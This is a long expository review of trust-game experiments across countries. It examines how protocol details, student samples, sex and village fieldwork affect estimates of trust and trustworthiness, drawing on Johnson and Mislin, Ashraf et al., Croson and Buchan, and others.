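A $10 endowment is a larger stake in a poor country than in a rich one. It is two days' wages where a day's work pays $5, but less than half an hour's where it pays $200. In *Cultures of Kindness*, Johnson and Mislin convert endowments at purchasing power parity, an exchange rate at which a sum buys the same goods in each country, but the converted sums can still be different shares of people's incomes. They expected larger stakes to reduce sending, because people take fewer risks in lotteries as the prizes grow, and a study in rural Bangladesh had found less trust at higher stakes. A team that uses American stakes in a poor country might therefore find less trust than it would have found with smaller ones.

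In the 1995 experiment, both players started with $10. Many later experimenters gave the receiver nothing, which is cheaper but may lead senders to pass more out of fairness. Others had each person play both roles with different partners. Burks and colleagues, cited by Johnson and Mislin, found that people sent less when they knew they would play both roles, and think this is because players feel less responsible for a partner when earnings depend on two separate games.

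Some experimenters pay only a few players, chosen at random. Johnson and Mislin expected this extra risk to discourage sending. The standard theory of choice under risk predicts no change, because if one player in ten is paid, the expected benefit of every option falls to a tenth, so the best option stays the same. Any effect of random payment would have to come from something else, such as players taking the game less seriously.

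In other experiments the partner is a computer program or an assistant, but the experimenters tell players they face a real participant. Many did not check whether players believed them. Players can have doubts even when the partner is real, as happened in Eckel and Wilson's study.

Students are easy to recruit, but they are younger than most other adults, and older people tend to give more to charity. Students may also be less typical in some countries than in others, since they are a small elite where few people go to university.

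Language and the experimenter's influence are harder to record in a data set. A phrase such as "send back" might suggest a debt in one language and a gift in another. One team usually runs all the sessions in a country, so any effect of how the team behaves, or of who players think is funding it, becomes part of that country's average.

### Two surveys of the same game

Johnson and Mislin pooled existing experiments to estimate how these details affect results. Their working paper, *Cultures of Kindness*, covers 84 replications with 11,913 people in 29 countries. The published article, *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), expands the data to 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. The two papers' findings differ, but researchers sometimes cite them as if they were the same.

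For the working paper, they looked through 262 published papers that cited the 1995 experiment and found 28 that repeated it. They found four more in library catalogues, 25 in two online archives of working papers, and seven in the reference lists of all these papers. Nearly half of the final 65 papers, counting the original, were working papers or articles awaiting publication. Many researchers had used the ordinary trust game only as a baseline for their own variation. Papers covering several countries or groups contributed several replications.

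The results varied widely. Senders passed 31 percent of their money on average in one study and 76 percent in another. Johnson and Mislin related each study's average to nine features of its protocol, giving more weight to larger studies. (They first transformed each share Y into ln(Y/(1 − Y)), which keeps the predicted shares between zero and one.)

Adjusting for protocol can reveal gaps that raw averages hide. Suppose Northland has two studies. Senders pass 40 percent in the one that doubles the money sent and 50 percent in the one that triples it. Southland has a single study, which triples the money, and senders there pass 45 percent. Both countries average 45 percent, but Northland is five points ahead when both triple the money. If Northland's researchers had only ever doubled the money and Southland's had only ever tripled it, an analyst could not tell from the two countries' data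 how much of any difference came from the multiplier and how much from the country. The analyst would have to estimate the multiplier's effect from other countries and assume it is the same everywhere.

### Which details changed behaviour

The table compares the results in the working paper with those Johnson and Mislin chose for the abstract and highlights of the published article. A dash means they mention no effect in the abstract or highlights.

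| | Share sent, working paper | Share sent, 2011 | Share returned, working paper | Share returned, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random payment | lower* | lower | no effect | – |
| Simulated partner | no effect | lower | too few studies | – |
| Larger stakes | lower | – | higher | – |
| Receiver has an endowment | lower* | – | higher | – |
| Higher multiplier | no effect | – | higher | higher |
| Playing both roles | – | – | lower** | lower |
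| Receiver plans for every transfer | no effect | – | lower** | – |
| Student players | higher** | – | lower | lower |
| Double-blind procedure | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |

*Not significant when Johnson and Mislin compared studies within the same country.
**Significant only when they did so.

The evidence on receivers is more consistent. In both versions, receivers returned smaller shares if they were students, played both roles or faced a lower multiplier. For senders, only the effect of random payment appears in both versions. In the working paper, that effect and the effect of the receiver's endowment on sending disappeared when the researchers compared studies within the same country. The endowment result agrees with Brülhart and Usunier's experiment with rich and poor receivers.

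Surprisingly, the working paper found no effect of the multiplier on senders, even though doubling makes sending much less profitable than tripling. Receivers in the 2011 data returned an average of 37 percent, according to *The determinants of trust*. At that rate, each dollar sent brings back $1.11 when tripled and 74 cents when doubled. Receivers also return smaller shares of doubled money, so the real loss is probably larger. Senders may not work this out, or kindness and obligation may matter more to them than the rate of return.

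The highlights of *Trust games* (2011) report no significant effect of the double-blind procedure on behaviour. This suggests that researchers can compare ordinary sessions with those that use envelopes and keys without the procedure causing a large gap in results. Anonymity may still matter, since Cox and Deck found an effect on reciprocity. The studies in a survey also differ in many other ways, and these differences can hide a moderate effect or create a false one.

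### How much is protocol and how much is country?

In the working paper, Johnson and Mislin attribute 44 percent of the variation in average trust and 32 percent of the variation in average trustworthiness to protocol. When they also allowed each country to have its own average level, the explained shares rose to 68 and 75 percent, and they credit the increase to national culture.

Part of that rise is an artefact, because 20 separate country levels will fit some of the random variation between studies even if the countries don't differ at all. The working paper's calculation left out nine averages for sending that were the only ones from their countries, leaving 75 averages from 20 countries. With so few studies, random country labels would raise the explained share for trust by about 16 percentage points on average, two thirds of the actual rise of 24. The same kind of calculation accounts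 for about half of the rise for trustworthiness. Nine irrelevant protocol features would explain only about 11 percent of the variation in trust, far less than the 44 percent that the actual features explain. The working paper therefore gives stronger evidence that protocol affects average trust than that nationality does.

Nationality could still matter for trustworthiness, and Johnson and Mislin examined whether ethnic diversity and income inequality could help explain why. They measured diversity as the probability that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic groups, and inequality by the Gini coefficient, a standard index of how unevenly income is distributed. Receivers returned less in more diverse and more unequal countries. When either measure was one standard deviation higher, the share returned was lower by about a third of a standard deviation, or roughly three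 percentage points. Neither measure was reliably related to the share sent.

The researchers suggest that people in divided societies are less sure what others expect of them and so are less likely to share a norm of kindness. Because the calculation held the amount sent constant, they think the pattern probably reflects kindness more than reciprocity. But receivers with a weaker sense of reciprocity would also return less for the same transfer, so the calculation cannot separate kindness from reciprocity.

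It is also hard to separate diversity from everything else that comes with it using data from only 29 countries. The three most diverse were Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania. Johnson and Mislin allowed for average income and past school enrolment, but those three countries have many other things in common. The participants may also have been unlike their country as a whole, since students at a prestigious university may be much less diverse. And the data did not show whether a low return came from living in a diverse country or from facing a partner who might belong to another group.

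In Johnson and Mislin's data, receivers seemed to return more in countries with more Muslims, but this depended almost entirely on Bangladesh, where 66 percent of people were Muslim. The next highest figure was 13 percent, for Bulgaria. All four Bangladeshi averages came from the same paper. Johnson and Mislin point this out and put little weight on the result.

The abstract of the 2011 article repeats the claim that protocol affects behaviour, but omits the percentages and any mention of diversity or inequality. The main geographical finding also changed. The working paper linked national characteristics to trustworthiness and not to trust, whereas the finding that Johnson and Mislin call robust in 2011 is that senders pass less in Africa than in North America.

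### Africa, North America and the regional averages

The regional averages for North America and Europe are close together, as the figures quoted in *The determinants of trust* show:

| | All regions | North America | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share sent | 50% | 52% | 54% |
| Average share returned | 37% | 34% | 37% |

(The article's introduction attributes the same overall averages to a survey of 84 experiments. Its results section correctly gives 162, with data on returns from 137.)

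Since North America and Europe are both above the overall average for sending, the other regions together must be below it. Choi and Storr (2020), in *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity*, write that senders in Africa passed the least compared with North Americans, followed by those in Asia, South America and Europe. The order for returns is different. North American receivers returned less than the world average, although North American senders passed slightly more, so a single ranking of countries from trusting to distrustful would be misleading.

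The African result may arise because senders expect less back, or because they need the money more and so are less willing to risk it. The samples also differ, since some African experiments, including one in Zimbabwe that Choi and Storr cite, took place in village communities. Researchers can adjust statistically for whether players were students, but not for everything that distinguishes a village from a campus. They also cannot tell from this adjustment whether two African countries resemble each other.

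### Few studies, most of them with students

Carlin, Love and Smith (2017), in *Measures of Interpersonal Trust*, updated Johnson and Mislin's data to 167 studies in 36 countries. They used 163 of them to relate average transfers to national income. Of these, 46 were from the United States and 117 were from the other countries, an average of about three each.

The studies in Johnson and Mislin's data averaged 148 people, or about 74 senders if each person played one role. In the six-country data from *The determinants of trust*, individual transfers had a standard deviation of about 30 percent of the endowment. With that much variation and one average-sized study per country, the margin of error for the difference between two countries' average transfers is about 10 percentage points. A gap of 8 points could easily be due to chance, even with identical protocols and random samples.

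The samples are far from random. When Carlin and colleagues excluded studies that used students, only 40 of the 163 remained, and only three of those were American. About 93 percent of the American studies had therefore used students, compared with 68 percent elsewhere. An unadjusted comparison between the United States and the rest of the world is thus partly a comparison between students and other adults.

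Leaving out students also made the relation between average transfers and national income three times as steep. Average transfers and two adjustments for protocol together explained 26 percent of the variation in income (measured on a logarithmic scale), up from 8 percent. Carlin and colleagues suggest that university students in different countries may have more in common with each other than with the rest of their own populations, in which case studies of students would understate differences between countries. But with only 40 studies left, a few unusual ones could also have produced the change.

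Individual choices are not very stable either. When 228 Spaniards played the trust game twice, the correlation between their two choices was 0.41 according to the paper's text and 0.48 according to its table. This is a serious problem for measuring one person's trust, but less serious for a national average, because random changes in individual choices largely cancel out in a big sample.

Publication bias is harder to assess. Johnson and Mislin searched for working papers to avoid relying only on published results, but they could not include experiments that nobody had written up. The bias may be modest for the average level of trust, since a researcher who uses the ordinary game as a baseline doesn't need any particular level to get published. It could be worse for comparisons between countries, because studies that find no national difference may be less likely to be published than studies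 that find a striking one.

### One protocol in six countries

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by running the same experiment everywhere with representative samples. *The determinants of trust* did this online with 7,236 people in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Britain and the United States. Everyone played both roles, every receiver had an endowment, and the experimenters paid for one randomly chosen task. These design choices might affect the level of trust, but they were the same in all six countries.

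Senders passed 60 percent on average. Germans passed the most, and people in the other countries passed 5 to 10 percentage points less. Nationality still explained only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in individual transfers, because people within each country differed so much. If individual choices have a standard deviation of 30 points, a 10-point gap between two groups of equal size explains less than 3 percent of the variation.

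This also helps explain why country seems so much more important in the working paper. Johnson and Mislin were explaining differences between study averages, and averaging removes most of the variation between individuals. Country can therefore account for much of the difference between averages but predict very little about what any one resident will do. In addition, all six countries in the online study are rich, and its researchers expect a more diverse set to differ more.

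The instructions were identical, but players knew that their partner lived in the same country as they did, so Japanese senders were judging Japanese receivers and German senders were judging German receivers. In Japan, 17 percent of senders passed a tenth of their money or less, compared with 6 percent elsewhere. Japanese receivers also returned smaller shares. Japanese senders may have been less trusting by temperament, or they may have correctly expected their partners to return less.

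The researchers describe their average return of 34 percent as similar to the 37 percent in Johnson and Mislin's data, but the two figures have different denominators. For a transfer of 5, receivers in the six countries returned 37 percent of 25 (the tripled transfer plus their own 10), or about 9.25, which is 62 percent of the tripled transfer. The difference between the two sets of results is therefore large, though it may exist only because receivers in the six countries could also give away their starting money.

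### The laboratory and the internet

Running the experiment online makes it easier to reach representative samples but harder to compare the results with laboratory studies. Players at home have less reason to believe that their partner exists, and different people may volunteer. Mayo and colleagues' online workers returned a larger share than Cox's laboratory students, but the two groups also differed in age, background and stakes, so playing online may not explain the difference.

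*In Online and Laboratory We Trust* (*Field Methods*, November 2025) directly compares three environments: an ordinary laboratory, an online game that players begin with an online meeting, and another online setting. Laboratory players normally see that other people are present, so the meeting helps to separate the effect of playing remotely on a computer from the effect of never having seen the other participants.

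*Eager beavers v. lazy slugs* (Eckel, Wilson and Youn, 2024) compares people who come to the laboratory when invited with people who respond only when they can take part online. Both groups play a trust game and games in which one person divides money between two others. If the groups have different preferences, moving an experiment online can change its results even when the screens and payments stay the same.

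### From regional averages to culture

Using the same protocol in two countries can show that they differ, but not that culture is the reason. Marini and Ulivieri (2024), in *Meta-analyses in Economic Psychology*, examined 103 meta-analyses from seven journals and found that only 25 considered where the data came from. Nineteen of those only compared regions or adjusted for them, as in the comparison between Africa and North America. They argue that such findings are hard to interpret because regions differ in income, law and government as well as in values.

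Marini and Ulivieri recommend replacing regional labels with measured national characteristics: a score for a cultural trait such as individualism, a measure of economic development, and a measure of ethnic, linguistic and religious diversity. They also recommend allowing for people in the same country or study being more alike than people chosen at random. In their analysis of experiments on risk, tax evasion and the dictator game, individualism predicted behaviour in all three after these adjustments.

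Behaviour in a laboratory game is unlikely to have caused a country's culture, which is one advantage of combining experiments with national culture scores. When researchers relate culture to real economic outcomes, prosperity may have shaped the values as much as the values shaped prosperity. But even with experiments, something else could cause both the culture and the behaviour. For example, individualism goes with wealth, and controlling for one measure of economic development may not account for everything about living in a rich country.

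Using national scores also risks the ecological fallacy, the assumption that a country's average describes the individuals in it. Marini and Ulivieri give the example of India, whose regions have very different cultures. An analysis would assign the score for the whole country to a trust game with students in one Indian city, even if those students had grown up with quite different values.

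## Do students in different countries trust and repay differently?

A few research teams have avoided mismatched protocols by running the same trust game with students in several countries. Students tend to be close in age and education wherever they live, which removes some differences that have little to do with nationality. Several teams also followed the precautions that Alvin Roth and colleagues used in 1991 for bargaining experiments in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. They checked translated instructions by having them translated back into the original language, and they chose stakes that would buy about the same amount in each country.

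### The United States, China, Japan and South Korea

Croson and Buchan (1999), in *Gender and Culture*, studied 186 students from the University of Pennsylvania, Nankai University, Tokyo University and Seoul National University, or about 23 pairs per country. Both players had $10 or its local equivalent, and envelopes kept their decisions anonymous. Senders passed about two thirds of their money on average, and only three passed nothing. Americans passed an average of $6.47, compared with $5.16 in the original 1995 experiment. Croson and Buchan attribute the increase to a treatment that allowed communication. This is plausible, since Buchan, Croson and Johnson (2006), in *Let's get personal*, found in four countries that personal conversation unrelated to the game made people considerably more generous.

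Receivers returned 31 percent of all the money they held, including their own $10. On average they paid back about half of the tripled money, so sending was very profitable. After allowing for the treatments, Croson and Buchan found that the share returned did not differ significantly between countries at the 5 percent level. The only country average they give for sending is the American one. A related working paper from 2000 reported that Chinese students sent significantly more than Americans, while Japanese and Korean students did not differ significantly from Americans.

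The article's main finding was that women returned a significantly larger share of what they held than men did (37.4 percent versus 28.6 percent). The gap grew to about 12 percentage points when the researchers allowed for country and treatment, and was still about 10 when they also allowed for the amount received. Allowing for country mattered because nearly half of the female receivers were American, compared with one in seven of the male receivers. (The regression table shows half these figures, evidently because the researchers coded men as −1 and women as 1. The intercept fits this coding, since it lies midway between the two averages.) Only six of the 47 Japanese and Korean receivers were women, so the study provides little evidence about sex differences in those two countries.

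While receivers waited for their envelopes, Croson and Buchan asked them how obligated they felt to return at least what the sender had passed. Among women, 57 percent answered "extremely obligated," compared with 24 percent of men. The researchers take this as a sign that women reciprocate more, since women who were simply more generous should also have sent more. However, receivers answered before deciding how much to return, and the question may have reminded them of a duty. Of the receivers, 85 percent returned at least what the sender had passed, whereas in the 1995 experiment many had kept nearly everything.

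Receivers who got more also returned a larger share, which the researchers interpret as a reward for trust. Some of this rise comes from how they measure the share. A receiver who always returns what the sender passed gives back $5 out of $25 (20 percent) after a transfer of $5, and $10 out of $40 (25 percent) after a transfer of $10. That is a rise of 5 percentage points, but the estimated rise between those two transfers was about 15, so this rule alone cannot explain it.

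### Repaying somebody else

Buchan, Croson and Dawes (2002), in *Swift Neighbors and Persistent Strangers*, studied the same four countries again, with 548 students from different universities in Beijing, Seoul, Osaka and Madison, Wisconsin. Some pairs played the ordinary trust game. In two other versions, receivers repaid a sender other than their own.

In the group version, sender A passed money to receiver B, and sender C passed money to receiver D. B then repaid C, and D repaid A. The four players had instructions on the same colour of paper and knew they formed a group. In the strangers version, each receiver repaid a randomly chosen sender, and nothing marked the players as a group.

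| Who gets the repayment | Average share sent | Share of tripled money returned |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver's own sender | 64% | 56% |
| Another sender in the group | 48% | 37% |
| A random sender | 39% | 33% |

A selfish sender would keep everything in the last two versions, because the transfer has no effect on what that sender gets back.

Countries differed significantly in both decisions. American and Chinese students sent more than Japanese and Korean students, while Chinese and Korean students returned more than Japanese and American students:

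| | Senders who passed at least half | Receivers who let a sender at least break even |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | 32% |
| China | 52% | 65% |
| South Korea | 44% | 74% |
| Japan | 44% | 34% |

Americans were the most willing to send a lot and the least likely to repay, while Koreans were cautious senders but the most reliable receivers. A single scale of national trust cannot describe these results. Buchan and colleagues conclude that trusting and repaying may be separate behaviours with separate motives.

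Only 56 of the roughly 274 senders played the ordinary game, or about 14 per country. Most of the evidence comes from versions in which receivers paid someone who had not trusted them. Perhaps American students saw less reason to do that, and would have repaid their own senders as often as Koreans did. The researchers found no significant sign that the versions affected countries differently, but with so few ordinary pairs they could easily have missed such a difference.

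The results also fit poorly with most theories of national trust. Buchan and colleagues list seven conflicting rankings that earlier work implied for these countries. Francis Fukuyama, for example, had argued that trust outside the family was high in the United States and Japan and low in China and Korea, but in the experiment China was near the top and Japan near the bottom. Americans did show more trust than the Japanese, which supports the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi's argument that Japanese cooperation relies on people monitoring and sanctioning each other, since they can't do either in an anonymous game played once.

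The usual contrast between individualist Americans and collectivist Asians does not explain the differences either. The students answered questions about, for example, living independently and keeping harmony in a group, and their answers had almost no correlation with nationality. The answers did predict how students treated the artificial groups. Individualists sent more to group members than to strangers, while collectivists treated both alike. The national differences in sending and returning remained after the researchers controlled for individualism.

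### France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Brazil and Russia

Marc Willinger and colleagues compared students in Strasbourg and Karlsruhe in 2003. *The Determinants of Trusting and Reciprocal Behaviour* (Csukás, Fracalanza and colleagues, 2008), a later study that Willinger also worked on, reports that the Germans sent significantly more than the French. German receivers returned 43 percent of the tripled money and French receivers 39 percent, but the difference was not significant. Receivers in both cities returned enough on average to make sending worthwhile, so unusually selfish receivers do not explain why the French sent less. French senders may, however, have expected to get back less than they would have.

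Csukás and colleagues ran the game with 20 pairs in each of five cities: Campinas, Athens, Moscow, and Budapest and Miskolc in Hungary. Each player had ten artificial banknotes, which the experimenters exchanged for local currency at a rate based on what students typically spend.

| | Average share sent | Average share returned |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 59% | 51% |
| Campinas | 59% | 44% |
| Budapest and Miskolc | 57% | 45% |
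| Athens | 35% | 28% |

Students in Athens sent about 23 percentage points less than students in the other three countries and returned about 17 points less, after the researchers adjusted for answers to a question about trusting strangers. The researchers reached these estimates by testing all seven ways of splitting the four countries into two groups. Making seven comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, but both differences remain significant after a correction for this.

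Receivers also differed in ways that the averages don't show. Across all countries, the two most common choices were to return a third of the tripled money, which refunds the sender, and two thirds, which leaves both players with the same amount. In Moscow, 13 of 20 receivers returned at least half. Receivers in Athens returned little on average, and only 4 of 19 returned more than a third, but none returned less than a tenth, while a few receivers in Campinas and Hungary did.

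Greece looks exceptional partly because of the countries it was compared with. Greek receivers returned about as much as the Minnesota students of 1995, for whom Csukás and colleagues list 30 percent. If the researchers had compared Athens only with Minnesota, they would have found no significant difference in repayment, though the Americans sent more.

### Similar transfers with different motives

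Ashraf et al. examined why students in different countries send and return money, as well as how much. In 2001 they recruited 118 students in Moscow, 129 in Cape Town and 112 in Boston. Besides choosing between gambles and certain payments, each student played three games with an endowment of 100 units:

- **Dictator game.** The student divided the 100 units with somebody who had none.
- **Tripled dictator game.** The experimenter tripled whatever the student gave away.
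- **Trust game.** Senders chose a transfer and stated how much they expected back. Receivers, who had no endowment, said how much they would return for each possible transfer from 10 to 100 units.

The endowment was worth $100, 1,000 roubles or 400 rand, enough to buy about 20 lunches in a student cafeteria in each country. To afford this, the experimenters paid only one randomly chosen pair for each game in a session. The experimenters who ran the sessions in Moscow and Cape Town also ran one in Boston, and found no sign that who ran a session affected the results.

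Senders passed 45 units on average, and receivers returned 27 percent of what they got. Students gave away 25 units in the ordinary dictator game and 24 in the tripled one. The averages and the distributions of choices did not differ significantly between the three countries in any game. Playing order mattered much more, as senders passed 37 units in the trust game when they played the dictator games first and 52 when they started with the trust game.

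To separate the senders' motives, Ashraf et al. estimated the equation

amount sent = a + b × expected share returned + c × gift in the tripled dictator game + background factors.

If sending is purely an investment, only b should matter, and if it is purely a gift, only c should. The estimates were 101 for b and 0.38 for c, both highly significant. A sender who expected 40 percent back instead of 30 therefore sent about 10 units more, and one who gave 10 more units in the tripled dictator game sent about 4 more.

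For receivers, the researchers related the share returned to the amount received and to the gift in the ordinary dictator game. They count it as reciprocity if a receiver returns a larger share of a larger transfer. The table shows how much of the variation in choices each calculation explains:

| Factors included | Amount sent | Share returned |
|---|---|---|
| Background factors only | 15% | 7% |
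| Background and kindness | 31% | 18% |
| Background and expectations (senders) or amount received (receivers) | 58% | 13% |
| All of these | 62% | 24% |

Expectations matter most for senders. They explain 31 percentage points of the variation in the amounts sent that kindness does not, while kindness explains only 4 points that expectations do not. Either could explain a further 12 points, because people who gave more also tended to expect more back. They may have assumed that others were like themselves.

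The estimate for expectations is probably too high. Senders earned nothing for accurate predictions, and someone who has decided to send a lot may justify it by predicting a good return. The calculation also includes at least nine people who sent nothing, for whom an expected share of the tripled money is undefined. If the researchers entered it as zero, that alone would have strengthened the link between expected returns and amounts sent.

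Even so, only 36 percent of those who sent something expected a profit, while 38 percent expected to lose money and 26 percent expected to break even. This is compatible with expectations being important, because kindness costs a sender less the more he or she expects back. Twenty-four senders passed less in the trust game than they gave away in the tripled dictator game, so Cox's subtraction would give them a negative amount of trust.

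Kindness explains more of what receivers return than reciprocity does. Whatever the size of the transfer, receivers who split the money evenly in the dictator game returned a share about 15 percentage points higher than those who gave nothing. Receivers also planned to return a larger share of larger transfers, which looks like a reward for trust. The difference between the smallest and largest transfers was about 14 points.

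Ashraf et al. show that a fixed idea of a fair division could produce the same pattern. A receiver who wants equal final amounts reasons as follows:

| Amount sent | Sender has left | Receiver has | Return needed for equality | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 100 | 0 | 300 | 150 | 50% |

The share rises steeply even though this receiver does not want to reward anyone. When the researchers replaced the simple measure of kindness with a prediction of this kind for each person, based on how they had divided money in the dictator game, the effect of the amount received became small and insignificant.

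This does not rule out reciprocity. The calculation assumed that all the students had a fixed division in mind, but only 53 percent behaved as if they did in the two dictator games. The calculation also misses some forms of reciprocity. A receiver who returns 40 percent of every transfer, but would give nothing to somebody who had not sent any money, is clearly repaying trust, yet the calculation would find no reciprocity because the share never changes.

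The article reports these results for the three countries together, but earlier versions emphasised national differences in motives. In *Is Trust a Bad Investment?*, Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2003) wrote that reciprocity mattered in the United States but hardly at all in Russia and South Africa. Their revised working paper (2004) attributed most of Americans' trustworthiness to reciprocity and linked that of Russians and South Africans to unconditional kindness. By 2006 the abstract mentioned only "some heterogeneity in motivation". The national contrast is tentative because, with about 60 receivers per country, an effect can easily be significant in one country and not in another even when the difference between the countries is not significant.

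If receivers in different countries return money for different reasons, they could return the same average share in the trust game and still behave differently in other situations. Suppose receivers in two countries both return 27 percent, in one because senders trusted them and in the other because they like to share. If a computer rather than the senders chose the transfers, receivers in the first country might keep the money, while those in the second would go on sharing it.

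The same can happen with senders. By the estimates above, a student who expects 40 percent back and would give away 10 units sends as much as one who expects 30 percent and would give away 37, so the two would look equally trusting in an ordinary trust game. But news that receivers had become less honest should discourage the first student more, because that student's sending depends more on expected repayment and less on kindness.

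### Men and women

*Sex differences in trust and trustworthiness* (Van Den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2020) combined 174 estimates from trust games and found almost the reverse of the 1999 result. Men sent more than women, by an average of 0.22 standard deviations (g = 0.22). Women and men did not differ significantly in trustworthiness (g = −0.04).

If individual transfers have a standard deviation of 30 percent of the endowment, as in the online study of six countries, a g of 0.22 is a difference of about 7 percentage points. The gap in the 1999 experiment was similar. Men sent 69.6 percent and women 63.0 percent, but with only 23 female senders the difference was not significant. A study would need about 325 senders of each sex to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size. Csukás and colleagues found a gap of 7.5 points, which just missed significance.

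The early result on returns has held up less well. Croson and Buchan found a difference between men and women of about half a standard deviation, whereas the meta-analysis's estimate is nearly zero. With 27 female receivers, only a gap of about 7 percentage points or more could have reached significance in their study, so a small true difference would have been either exaggerated or missed. Later student studies did not find this difference. Buchan and colleagues found no significant effect of sex on either decision in the same four countries, although most of their receivers were repaying someone other than the person who had sent them money. In Csukás and colleagues' data, men returned 42.7 percent and women 42.5 percent, and Ashraf et al. also found no difference.

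A meta-analysis can compare the sexes more cleanly than it can compare countries, because men and women in the same session normally have the same instructions, stakes and experimenter. The reason men send more is less clear. Van Den Akker and colleagues suggest that men respond more strongly to the multiplier. They base this on finding no significant sex difference in trust in gift-exchange games, in which one player offers another a payment and the other can respond generously. But g was 0.15 in those games, based on only 35 estimates, and may not differ from the 0.22 found in the trust game.

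An experiment by James Andreoni and Lise Vesterlund, which Croson and Buchan describe, gives the idea some support. Women gave more than men when each dollar they gave up was worth a dollar to the recipient, but men gave more when it was worth three. Ashraf et al. likewise found that kindness in the tripled dictator game was more closely related to transfers in the trust game for men than for women, while expectations mattered more for women. But the men and women in their study did not differ significantly in how much they sent.

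### What a student sample can say about a nation

Most of these studies recruited from one university per country, so they cannot separate differences between countries from differences between universities. Only the Hungarian data allow a direct check. Csukás and colleagues found no significant difference between Budapest and Miskolc, but they had only 20 pairs in each city. Given the variation in their data, the averages for two groups of 20 senders would have to differ by about 18 percentage points to be significant. A test with samples this small could therefore miss a 10-point difference between two Hungarian universities or between two countries.

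Repeating a comparison at other universities is a better test, and the results so far are mixed. Chinese senders were among the most trusting in both four-country studies, but returns differed significantly between countries only in the second, which also used different versions of the game. Moscow's students returned the largest share in the 2008 study. Ashraf et al. also found that Russians returned about 7 points more than white Americans after allowing for background, though their simple comparison of the three countries found no significant difference. Both teams recruited in Moscow, so the higher returns may be specific to the capital. Csukás and colleagues themselves warn that Russian students in urban and rural areas behave differently.

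They also point out that Campinas is one of the richest cities in Brazil and that nearly all its students come from rich families. Using students in every country makes the samples similar in education, but not in social position within each country.

South Africa shows how much the choice of students could affect a national average. Ashraf et al. found their largest difference there, between white senders, who passed an average of 52 units, and non-white senders, who passed 33. Part of the gap remained after they controlled for expectations, kindness, economic situation and other background factors. They connect it with discrimination, since earlier research had found less trust in groups that had historically felt discriminated against. A sample split evenly between the two groups would average 42.5 units, while one that was four-fifths non-white would average about 37, even if each group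 behaved the same way in both samples.

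## What happens when the game leaves the university?

Johnson and Mislin's finding that Africans send less than North Americans is hard to interpret because most American trust games have used students, while several African ones have used villagers. The African field results also vary widely. Senders passed 30 percent of their money in a Nairobi slum and 69 percent in two Cameroonian villages, compared with a North American average of 52 percent.

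### Playing without a laboratory

Many villagers cannot read, so researchers explain the game aloud. *Trust and Expected Trustworthiness* (Barr, 2001) describes how this worked in 24 villages in Zimbabwe. Each player met separately with the experimenter and an assistant, who followed a script in Shona, the local language. The assistant went through examples, asked questions and turned away anyone who could not show that they understood.

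Testing people face to face makes a double-blind procedure impractical, and players may act more generously when a visitor knows their choices. Johnson and Mislin found no effect of the double-blind procedure, but most of their data came from students, who may care less about a visiting researcher's opinion. Spoken examples used to explain the game can also suggest answers. Receivers in Zimbabwe mostly returned nothing, the exact amount sent, or twice that amount. American data did not show these three clusters, and Barr suspects they arose because the examples used the same easy sums.

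Coins and banknotes limit what senders can choose. In Zimbabwe a sender had four notes, so the options were nothing, a quarter, half, three quarters or everything. Carter and Castillo (2003), in *Does It Take More than Markets to Get Ahead?*, gave South African senders five coins of 2 rand, so nobody could pass exactly half. Over 70 percent passed two or three coins. The median transfer was 40 percent in some communities and 60 percent in others, but this difference is only one coin and may not reflect a large difference in trust.

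Researchers usually base the stakes on local wages. In *Does Trust Extend beyond the Village?*, Etang, Fielding and Knowles gave Cameroonian senders 800 CFA francs, about half a day's wage and enough to buy 1.5 kilograms of rice. In *Is There Reciprocity in a Reciprocal-Exchange Economy?*, Greig and Bohnet gave each player in Nairobi 50 Kenyan shillings, a quarter to a third of a day's income. Half a day's wage may still matter more to a family without savings than to a student. The timing of payment could also affect choices, because people may give money away more easily if they have never held it. The Cameroonian players waited a week for all their money, including what they had kept.

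Anonymity is harder to achieve among neighbours. Each Zimbabwean village had between 4 and 11 pairs, and players knew that their partner came from their own village, so a receiver might worry about being found out. Receivers did return less when more people attended the session, as one would expect if larger groups felt more anonymous. But the relation was no longer significant when Barr allowed for similarities between people in the same village.

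Even if the game were perfectly anonymous, someone who has lived in a village for decades would know roughly how honest people there are, so the game would measure trust in a familiar group rather than in strangers. Players knew 30 percent of the people in the room by name in South Africa and 6 percent in Nairobi.

### Four results

| | Zimbabwe | South Africa | Nairobi | Cameroon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
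| Players | 141 pairs | 283 people, in both roles | 134 pairs | 140 pairs |
| Multiplier | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Average share sent | 43% | 53% | 30% | 69% |
| Average share returned | 43% | 38% | 49% | 47% |
| Break-even share | 33% | 33% | 50% | 33% |

Sending was profitable on average everywhere except Nairobi, where senders ended up with 47 of their 50 shillings. (Receivers there returned 49 percent on average but only 41 percent of all the doubled money, because those who got more returned smaller shares.)

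Any ranking is rough because the protocols differed. The South Africans always played a dictator game first, and transfers in Ashraf et al.'s experiment were much lower when that game came first. The Cameroonians told the experimenter their choices aloud, which may have raised transfers. Nairobi's low figure is partly due to the doubling of money sent, but Greig and Bohnet cite other experiments with doubling in which Dutch citizens sent 44 percent and American students 83 percent.

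### Kindness in South Africa and Cameroon

Carter and Castillo wanted to separate trust and trustworthiness from altruism, so they had each participant play a dictator game, then the trust game as both sender and receiver. People gave away 42 percent of their money in the dictator game and sent 53 percent in the trust game, which leaves 11 percentage points for trust.

However, the experimenter did not triple the gift in the dictator game, so the subtraction assumes that people would give away the same share of their money either way. Somebody who instead wanted the other person to end up with 42 percent of the total would need to give only 19 percent of their money if the gift were tripled, and trust would then account for about 34 percentage points. Ashraf et al.'s students gave away almost the same amount in dictator games whether or not their gift was tripled, which supports the original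 assumption.

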